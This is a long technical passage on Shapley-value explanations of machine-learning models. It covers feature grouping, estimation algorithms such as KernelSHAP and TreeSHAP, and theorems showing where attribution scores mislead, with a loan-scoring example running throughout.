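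Rebuilding the original table from the scores of the two complete methods gives different errors. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features but 1 point too high for every pair. For example, it gives income and debt 6 + 0 + 5 = 11 points instead of 10. Faith-Shap is half a point too low for each single feature and half a point too high for each pair. Its score of −0.5 for debt comes from this error and doesn't mean that debt alone lowers the predicted risk.

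Interaction scores preserve information that single scores lose, but there are many more of them. The 23 features in the car insurance data form 253 pairs.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. They recommend grouping either by meaning or by statistical dependence. For a model of house prices, a group based on meaning might contain the distances to shops, public transport and a gym. To group by dependence, the analyst runs a clustering algorithm that puts strongly correlated features together. Such groups reduce the arbitrary division of credit, but they may be hard to name.

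Images and text also have natural units, such as the superpixels found by segmentation software and sentences, and a time series can be cut into intervals. Groups can also be learned during training. In Sum-of-Parts, one part of the network selects groups for each input, with 20% of the features in each group. Such groups can adapt to the image or text, but they depend on another trained component that may itself need explaining.

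Groups based on meaning may overlap. Biologists sort genes into pathways, which are sets of genes that work together in a process such as energy production, and one gene can belong to several. Treating groups as players normally requires each feature to belong to exactly one group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) instead adds up the scores of the genes in each pathway, then corrects the totals for genes counted more than once. A remainder covers genes that belong to no pathway.

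They applied this to models that predicted Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast cancer tumours, and found earlier biological studies that supported several of the pathways with high scores. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. A stronger test would check whether pathways with low scores have less support in the literature.

In the 2026 paper *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues use group scores to measure how much the genes of patients with colorectal cancer matter for predicting survival without progression of the disease. Their data cover 845 patients, 253 of whom had an event such as a relapse. The genetic features are a large set of gene expression measurements (how active each gene is) and a few summaries, including an established classification of tumours into molecular subtypes. The other features are disease stage,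 age, gender and the side of the colon where the tumour is.

Researchers usually answer this question by adding the genetic data to a model that already has the clinical features and measuring the improvement. The improvement is often disappointingly small. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that a small improvement doesn't make the genes irrelevant. If the genes help determine the stage of the disease, a model that includes the stage already has much of the information they provide.

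The earlier pair of features with correlation 0.8 shows how much the method matters. Suppose the stage determines the outcome and the other feature summarises the genes. The genes' share of the variance is zero if the analyst leaves them out and retrains, and 32% with the ordinary Shapley value. If the genes must enter before the stage, their share rises to 64%.

Van de Wiel and colleagues use this last approach, which treats groups as players and applies the asymmetric Shapley value. With genes, stage and age as the players, three orders are permitted, because the genes must enter before the stage but age can enter at any point. The stage enters after the genes alone in one order, and after both genes and age in the other two. They use the conditional rule because the marginal rule would ignore the dependence between genes and stage that the ordering is meant to represent. In one of their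 simulations, requiring this order changed the genes from half as important as another variable to twice as important.

The change comes from the assumption that genes influence the stage and not the reverse. This is reasonable for inherited genes, but less certain for gene expression in a tumour, which may also change as the disease advances. The asymmetric score also measures something different from the usual score. It is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much of the outcome may originate with the genes. A hospital that already knows the stage and is deciding whether to pay for a genetic test needs to know how much the test would improve the prediction, even if the improvement is small.

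### What grouping and encoding can hide

A group score can hide effects that cancel out. If one feature raises the predicted risk by 5 points and another in the same group lowers it by 5, the sum is zero. This is the correct net effect, but a reader may conclude that the model uses neither feature.

Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation, but it measures how far a typical feature in the group moves the prediction, not the direction or the net effect. *GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026) scores each feature by its mean absolute SHAP value over a dataset and then averages these scores within each group. If the two features always scored +5 and −5, their group would get 5. The average also depends on group size, so adding three features that the model never uses would lower it from 5 to 2. Luo and colleagues use the scores to decide which groups a second model should keep, where direction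 doesn't matter. The scores would be misleading as an explanation of one applicant's result.

How features are grouped also affects which factor looks most important. In the loan game, income has the highest score, 9 points, when the features are separate. If the bank combines debt and missed payments into a single player called "credit history", income rises to 9.5 points but falls to second place, because credit history gets 12.5. A bank could use this grouping to draw less attention to income without changing the model or making an error in the calculation.

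Changing how the data represent a feature can have an even larger effect. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on US census data, then changed the data used for the explanations without changing the models. In one case, they divided age into 12 equal-width intervals and replaced each person's age with the median for the interval. For one person, the size of age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth place. Both sets of scores implied the same decision, so checking that they add up to the prediction wouldn't reveal the change.

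In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places. When age started in first place, it frequently fell by three to five. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. They also show that a company could search for intervals that hide the influence of age while barely changing the predictions.

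Replacing ages with interval medians changes the numbers the model receives, not just their labels. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) makes this point and compares the effect on SHAP and LIME. Dividing numerical features into intervals changed the predicted class for only 0.8% to 5.8% of records, but most records got materially different SHAP scores. The feature rankings barely changed, and rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than the intervals did. These results suggest that ordinary choices of intervals rarely cause large changes in rank. They are less reassuring when a company deliberately searches for a favourable choice, because it needs to find only one.

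Categorical features create a related problem because software often encodes each one as several columns of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding). A smoking feature becomes two columns, "smoker" and "non-smoker", and both may get credit for the same fact. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of such columns. Jullum and colleagues recommend treating the columns as one player, which also keeps the calculation from creating a person who is both a smoker and a non-smoker.

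## How Shapley values are computed

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the value of every one. With 30 features, there are 1,073,741,824 coalitions, and a model that makes 1,000 predictions per second would take about 12 days to evaluate them for one applicant. If the marginal rule averages over 100 past applicants, the calculation takes more than three years. Sorting the 30 features into five groups leaves 32 coalitions, which take about three seconds with the same averaging.

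Analysts who need scores for single features either use a shortcut for their type of model or estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe the shortcuts as much faster and the sampling methods as more flexible but subject to random error.

### Models with a fast exact method

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. Because of completeness, subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average. Most of the proof is devoted to the converse, that a fast way to compute averages also gives a fast way to compute Shapley values.

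A model's average output is easy to compute for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees. It is hard to compute for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. To see why, suppose three features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, their weights are proportional to 1, 2 and 3, and the curve is so steep that the output is practically 1 when the total exceeds 3 and practically 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible inputs have totals above 3, so the average output is about 3/8.

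Each input can be seen as dividing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into two piles. Unless the piles are equal, exactly one of them sums to more than 3, so the average would be 4/8 if no equal split existed. The actual average is 1/8 lower, which means that two of the eight inputs, {3} and {1, 2}, split the numbers equally. A fast method for computing such averages would therefore also count the equal splits of any list of numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for long lists of large numbers. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard #P-hard.

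Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to other value functions. Together, the two papers give this picture when the distribution of the features comes from a finite set of past records:

| Model | Marginal rule or single baseline | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | fast | hard |
| Decision tree | fast | hard |
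| Many trees, explaining their total | fast | hard |
| Many trees, explaining the final class | hard | hard |
| Neural network | hard | hard |

The conditional rule is hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features, because correlated features still get credit.

The choice of output also affects how hard the calculation is. A bank whose model combines many decision trees can quickly compute exact scores for the predicted risk, but it has no such method for the decision to reject. With logistic regression, the bank can explain the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the marginal scores take one multiplication per feature.

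All these hardness results concern exact scores in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates for the models people actually use.

### Sampling orders

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features and average each feature's marginal contributions over those orders. The estimates satisfy completeness for any number of orders, because the contributions in each order satisfy it.

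The typical error after $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution from one order to the next. For debt in the loan game, $\sigma$ is 5.4 points, so the typical error after 100 random orders is 0.54 points. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.054 points, takes 100 times as many orders, or 10,000.

Rankings can be wrong even when the scores look precise. The missed payments score only 1 point more than debt, and 100 random orders would put the two in the wrong order about 13% of the time. (With three features nobody would sample, since six orders give the exact answer, but the arithmetic is the same with thirty.)

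### KernelSHAP

Order sampling also uses each model run inefficiently. The value of a coalition enters the calculation for only two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses each value for all the features at once by turning the problem into a regression. It looks for scores whose sums come as close as possible to the coalition values:

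$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(|S|)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i}\phi_i=v(N)$$

A coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The solution is exactly the Shapley value when all coalitions are included. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

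In the loan game, each of the six coalitions in the sum has a weight of 1/3. Without the constraint, the best fit is 6 for income, 3 for debt and 4 for the missed payments, a total of 13. The constraint requires a total of 22, and the missing 9 points are split equally. Each score rises by 3, which gives the Shapley values of 9, 6 and 7.

With many features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions, drawn with probability proportional to their weights. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic. According to regression theory, each data point should be sampled in proportion to its leverage, a measure of how much it can influence the fit. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of size $s$ has leverage $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so sampling by leverage draws every size equally often.

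With ten features, about 39% of KernelSHAP's samples contain either one feature or all but one, compared with 22% under leverage sampling. For a related estimator, *Adalina* (2026) derives an optimum between the two, at 30%.

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP on average across eight datasets. On data from a US health survey, with ten model runs per feature, the mean squared error was 5.4% of the squared size of the scores for basic KernelSHAP, 0.71% for the optimised version and 0.51% for Leverage SHAP. These correspond to typical errors of 23%, 8% and 7% of the size of the scores. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP on this dataset therefore came from techniques that the library already used.

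They also prove that a nearly optimal regression fit is possible with a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. A nearly optimal fit guarantees less about the accuracy of the scores when features interact strongly, because even the best additive scores then fit the game poorly.

### Why pairing helps

The library's most effective technique is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests of different sample sizes, pairing reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more.

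In order sampling, pairing means using each order together with its reverse. In the loan game, debt contributes 4 points in the order A, B, C and 6 in the order C, B, A, an average of 5. The other two pairs both average 6.5. The variance of these pair averages is 0.5, compared with 14.5 for the average of two independently drawn orders.

The improvement is this large because each two-feature dividend goes to one feature in the first order and to the other in the reverse order, so every pair of orders splits it equally. Only the 3 points that need all three features still cause random variation.

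Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the general explanation. The Shapley formula can be rearranged as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\big[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\big].$$

Shapley values depend only on the difference in value between each coalition and its complement. Pairing, which means sampling the two together, therefore removes from the estimate anything that raises both by the same amount. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions to the KernelSHAP regression and proves that pairing alone improves the estimate as much as adding every two-feature interaction.

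Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, builds on this. It fits a set of decision trees to the sampled coalition values to find the important interactions, then runs a regression that includes them. It writes the interactions in a form where those among an even number of features cancel out of the Shapley value, so the regression can omit them.

The table shows some of their results with about 100 model runs per feature. Each number is a mean squared error as a percentage of order sampling's error. RegressionMSR, a 2025 method, also fits trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors.

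| Model explained | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 14 tokens | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Image model, 16 patches | 29% | 8% | 11% |
| Trees on health data, 79 features | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Trees on crime data, 101 features | 28% | 21% | 5% |

The squared error of order sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so the method would need about 60 times as many orders to match OddSHAP's accuracy on the health data.

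These gains are less certain for large neural networks. Researchers need the exact scores to measure an error, and with many features they can compute those scores only for models that allow a shortcut, such as trees. All the tests with more than 16 features therefore used trees. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more features were negligible in the tree models but not in the two neural networks. A competing method that assumes there are no such interactions beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models but did much worse on the networks.

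### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP for tree models in 2018. To find the value of one coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a split uses a present feature, the algorithm follows the branch for the applicant's value. If the feature is absent, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way.

TreeSHAP sends all the coalitions down each tree together. Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size, so at each split the algorithm needs to update only one total per size rather than one per coalition. The number of steps for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$ grows as $T\,L\,D^2$. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, this is about a million steps, whether the data have 30 features or 300.

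Van den Broeck and colleagues disproved the original claim that this procedure gives exact conditional scores. Their counterexample uses six records of two features: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. Suppose a tree splits on $x_1$ first and outputs 6 for the record (0,0) and 0 for everything else. With only $x_1=0$ present, the algorithm returns 4, because two of the three training records on that branch have $x_2=0$. With only $x_2=0$ present, it weights both branches of the first split equally and returns 3, although the true conditional average is 4.

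The scores for (0,0) are then 2.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. A tree that computes the same function but splits on $x_2$ first reverses them, so in this mode the scores can depend on how the tree arranges its splits. The marginal and conditional rules would both give a score of 2 to each feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues also show that no correction could make the algorithm both exact and fast for the conditional rule, unless the hard counting problems can be solved quickly.

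TreeSHAP's other mode uses background records and computes exact marginal scores for them. It compares the applicant with one background record at a time and looks at each leaf separately. Let $a$ be the number of features on the path to the leaf whose conditions only the applicant meets, and $b$ the number whose conditions only the background record meets. A mixture of the two records reaches the leaf only if it takes all $a$ features from the applicant and all $b$ from the background record. (If neither record meets the conditions on some feature, no mixture gets there.) A leaf with output $c$ therefore contributes

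$$+c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{and}\quad-c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each of the $a$ features and each of the $b$ features, respectively.

Suppose a small tree predicts a 5% risk for anyone without missed payments, 12% for missed payments with low debt and 30% for missed payments with high debt. The applicant has missed payments and high debt, and the background record has neither:

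- The 30% leaf gives 15 points to each feature.
- The 12% leaf gives 6 to the missed payments and −6 to the debt.
- The 5% leaf gives −5 to the missed payments.

The totals are 16 for the missed payments and 9 for the debt, which add up to the difference of 25. The algorithm repeats this for every background record and tree, then averages the results over the records and adds them over the trees. Its running time grows with the number of background records, but it doesn't have to list the coalitions.

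### Learning to predict the scores

Sampling must be repeated for each prediction, which wastes computation if a bank wants explanations for a million applicants. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, instead trains a second neural network to output all the scores for a record at once. Training uses the KernelSHAP regression, drawing random records and coalitions and penalising the network when its scores for the features in a coalition don't add up to the coalition's value, so nobody has to compute exact scores beforehand.

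Once the network is ready, it produces each explanation in a single run, but its errors are harder to control than those of order sampling. An analyst who doubts a sampled score can draw more orders, whereas running the network again gives the same score. A sensible check is to compare the network's scores with sampled estimates for some records, especially records unlike those in the training data.

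### Errors that more samples can't reduce

Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to measure, because an analyst can repeat the estimate on resampled coalitions and see how much the scores vary. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) develops margins of error based on this variation for a version of KernelSHAP that never draws the same coalition twice. Its estimates were about as accurate as those of the existing software package shapr.

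A narrow margin of error means only that the estimate is close to the exact score for the chosen value function. The two loan tables gave debt 6 and 8 points, and sampling would approach either number just as reliably. Under the marginal rule, the score also depends on which background records are used. Fumagalli and colleagues used 50 background records for their tree models, so their "exact" scores are exact only for those 50. If predictions vary by 10 points between records, an average over 50 has a typical error of 1.4 points, and evaluating more coalitions does not reduce it.

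The model is another source of error. If the bank had trained it on other applicants, the model would have been somewhat different, and so would the scores. This matters little to an applicant who asks about a decision made by the model in use, but a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn about people.

*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) presents RuleSHAP, a method for researchers of this kind. It combines a linear model with if-then rules taken from decision trees, such as "age over 50 and high glucose". Fitting it by Bayesian regression produces many plausible versions of the model instead of one. Each version gives its own Shapley values, and the middle 95% of the values for each feature and person form an interval. A path to a leaf is also an if-then rule, and the paper's exact formula for a rule is equivalent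 to the leaf formula above.

They applied RuleSHAP to blood pressure and cholesterol in a Dutch health study, using data from 10,000 people. As a check, they added four features of pure noise, and the intervals for these features' scores all included zero. They also compared RuleSHAP with two other Bayesian methods in simulations where noise made up about 80% of the variation in the outcome, using 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes. RuleSHAP wrongly flagged irrelevant features least often and detected relevant ones most often. With small samples, however, it missed a purely nonlinear effect.

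RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a September 2026 news item from Fokkema's research centre, presents the method as a way to move beyond explaining individual predictions. The intervals make that more reasonable, but they apply only to RuleSHAP's own model, so a bank can't use them for the scores of a model it already has. They are also calculated using the marginal rule and don't include uncertainty about whether that rule is the right one.

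## What theorems show attributions cannot tell

Even an exactly computed Shapley value can seem to point the wrong way. Take a model with one feature, $f(x)=x^2$, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, so that the average output is 1/3. At $x=0.1$ the output is 0.01, and completeness alone fixes the score:

$$\phi=0.01-\tfrac13\approx-0.32.$$

The negative score is correct as a comparison, since the output of 0.01 is below the average, but it doesn't show which way the output moves when $x$ changes. Someone who wants a higher output might take the score as a reason to lower $x$, even though lowering $x$ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the output to 0. Raising $x$ to 0.2 raises the output to 0.04.

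Now suppose the model still outputs $x^2$ between −0.1 and 0.3 but does something else outside that range. If its outputs outside the range average −1.24, the score at $x=0.1$ becomes +1. If they average 0.0067, the score is zero. The scores differ even though both of these models are identical to the original near $x=0.1$.

### No better than a coin toss

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a given record, for example whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The user sees only the scores and answers "rises" or "falls", possibly choosing partly at random.

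They measure the user's success by two numbers. Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model whose output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model whose output falls. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no way of reading the scores can do better:

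$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule have this property. When features are correlated, conditional scores don't have it, because they can give $x_2$ a nonzero score in the model $f=x_1$. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover them.

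The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the record's value, and the baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A single training record outside it is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either way near the record and follow a few straight pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks meet this condition easily, but linear models don't.

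The proof uses models that depend on only one feature, $j$. For such a model, linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, and feature $j$ gets

$$\phi_j=f(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)].$$

Changing the model far from the record can move the average on the right to any value, so a rising model and a falling model can have exactly the same scores. The user can't tell them apart and therefore answers "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. Sensitivity is then at most $p$ and specificity at most $1-p$.

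Grouping the features doesn't avoid the problem, since Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to arbitrary groups. For example, when only one group affects the output, its score is again the output minus an average that depends on distant records. The plain gradient does avoid the problem for small enough changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the record.

### Is the worst case typical?

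One could object that the theorem concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models in the class, so a single pair of models can reduce their sum to 1. A method of interpreting scores that worked for 99% of the models people train would still fail this standard.

As part of their response, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x=1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. This is true when the baseline averages zero, a condition they don't state. With $n=2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31% of models. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the conditions they do state, the signs disagree for only 2%.

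They also ran an experiment on ordinary neural networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

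The first task, recourse, was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output. The team guessed "raise" whenever the feature's score was above a threshold. The second task was to detect whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this they used the absolute value of the score. They tried 40 thresholds for each task.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Three methods that are more local did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These were gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On images, every method was close to chance.

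The recourse results are less damaging than they look, because the guessing rule would fail even for a linear model. If the model multiplies a feature by $w$, the feature's marginal score is $w(x-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is its average, so the score has the opposite sign to $w$ for every record below the average. Dividing the score by $x-\bar x$ would recover the slope exactly, but the rule uses the score as it is. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem if the baseline is each feature's minimum, because $x$ is never below it. This probably explains why that baseline generally did better in the experiment than a baseline of average values. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published studies do read scores by their sign and size, so the experiment is good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about the slope.

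The image results are also narrow, because the researchers tested single pixels, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output. Their SHAP software removed pixels in blocks, so it wasn't designed to measure the effect of a single pixel.

### What one must already know

The reply about worst cases raises the question of how much a user must know about a model before its scores become informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of models consistent with what the user already knows. Learning the prediction for one record rules out some of these models, and learning the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less able to fit random labels. This ability, known as Rademacher complexity,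 is a standard measure of how varied a set of functions is.

SHAP scores are not informative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny, steep wiggle at the record can give the model any slope there without changing its outputs elsewhere. Gradients become informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small.

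Anyone who dismisses the theorem as a worst case therefore needs to say what rules out the bad cases. Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough, because the theorem still holds for piecewise linear models with such a limit, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose that a model is simple, or supply explanations valid for a whole neighbourhood of the record.

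However, they go too far in concluding that these explanations provide no tangible information without such additions. Together with the prediction, SHAP scores reveal the model's average output, which is a fact about the model even if knowing it does not reduce the Rademacher complexity.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model. Anyone who can compute Shapley values can run the model on inputs of their choice. A bank employee who wants to know how the predicted risk would change if the applicant owed $5,000 less can enter the lower debt and run the model once. This gives the exact change in predicted risk for that input without any attribution.

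Ruling out every effect within a range takes more queries and a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01. To rise by 0.01 and come back down, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch of at least 0.02, which is 40% of the range. Five random queries find a bump that wide 92% of the time. A bump at the end of the range can be half as wide, and finding it with 90% probability takes eleven queries.

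The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when features can change together. For ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, and the same calculation gives roughly 200 million for 20 pixels. A well-chosen group reduces this number. A user who suspects that the model relies on a watermark can erase the whole watermark and run the model once, instead of testing every combination of pixel values.

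Queries of this kind answer only one of the four questions about the loan applicant, which is what would change the output.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Other theorems concern the features that guarantee a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a set of features as sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

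One could instead look for the minimal sets of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction. Researchers have proved that a feature belongs to at least one of these sets exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal set of the other kind.

Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute value. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank flags an application for review if the applicant has no guarantor and at least one of three warning signs: heavy debt, missed payments or a recent job loss. This applicant has no guarantor and no warning signs, so the output is 0 (not flagged). Assume all 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely.

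The only minimal sufficient set consists of the three absent warning signs. The guarantor is irrelevant, because an applicant with no warning signs passes with or without one. The Shapley value, however, depends on the average output for every coalition:

| Warning signs known to be absent | Guarantor unknown | Known to have no guarantor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/16 | 14/16 | 7/16 |
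| 1 | 6/16 | 12/16 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each coalition size has the same total weight, so the score for having no guarantor is the average of the last column, 17/64 or about 0.27. Each absent warning sign gets −15/64, or about −0.23, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score.

The score reflects a real pattern, since knowing that an applicant has no guarantor doubles the average chance of a flag, from 7/16 to 14/16. This applicant escaped the flag despite that disadvantage, and the scores are reasonable as a comparison with other applicants. But someone who used the ranking to find out what secured the result would start with a fact that made no difference to it.

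Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example that is harder to defend. A model with two yes-or-no features has these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the record $x_1=x_2=1$, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. The average output is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 2 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both. The scores are therefore

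$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=1.$$

The feature that determines the output has a score of zero, and the whole attribution goes to the other feature. As in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this happens because the scores also depend on the model's outputs for other inputs. The −5 and the 3 are outputs for records with $x_1=0$, and changing them changes the scores but not the model's outputs when $x_1=1$.

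Such examples don't require unusual numbers or sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with limited steepness in which the deciding feature still scores zero and the irrelevant one does not. They also prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no classifier gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but despite the word "pervasively" in the paper's title, they don't measure how often trained models produce them.

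### Repairing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues cite papers from 2024 on correcting SHAP scores. The natural place to correct the scores is the value function, and the two examples show what the correction must achieve.

A mild change defines a coalition's value as the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the coalition's features are fixed. In the two-feature model, this makes the scores 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, because it no longer matters whether a different output is −5 or 3. But it doesn't help in the guarantor example, where the output is already 0 or 1 and the change only reverses the signs of the scores.

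A stricter value function gives a coalition 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The lack of a guarantor then scores 0, and each absent warning sign scores 1/3. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. For any classifier, adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the null player axiom gives that feature a score of 0. Adding a relevant feature does so at least once and never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its score is positive.

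The stricter scores divide responsibility for guaranteeing a prediction, rather than dividing the predicted risk itself. A coalition of features that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a different prediction is therefore given no more value than an empty one. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. When the output is a number, someone must decide how large a difference counts as a change, and that choice can affect which features count as relevant. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that logical explanations can also take a lot of computation.

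Whether the original scores are wrong depends on whether one accepts this definition of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends it against one alternative, which would count only the sufficient sets with the fewest features. Any feature that is irrelevant under the first definition is also irrelevant under the alternative, so the counterexamples still hold. This doesn't settle whether a feature outside every minimal sufficient set should score zero. An analyst who wants to compare an applicant with the average has no reason to require that, but the requirement is much more reasonable when the scores are presented as the reasons for a decision.

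### Equally good models, opposite rankings

Scores that describe a model correctly may still depend on which of several equally accurate models training happened to produce. Suppose two features are nearly copies of each other, both average zero, and a record has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1.1$. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ may predict the outcome equally well. Under the marginal rule, the first model gives scores of 1 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 1.1. Scored as a group, the pair gets 1 from the first model and 1.1 from the second, so the group score barely changes between them.

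Researchers call a set of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, use such sets to argue that a ranking of features can't have all of three properties: it agrees with the scores of each model, it stays the same for all the models, and it decides every pair of features. (They call the last property completeness, which has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.)

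Suppose one model scores feature $j$ above feature $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A ranking that decides every pair must put one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is the same for all models, it contradicts the second model.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion rests almost entirely on its premise. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't establish that real models meet them. The preprint also misreports earlier work by stating that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their theorem is about what users of such methods can infer.

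Caraker and colleagues used 77 public datasets to test how often good models give different feature rankings. On each dataset they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models differed from the majority on which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

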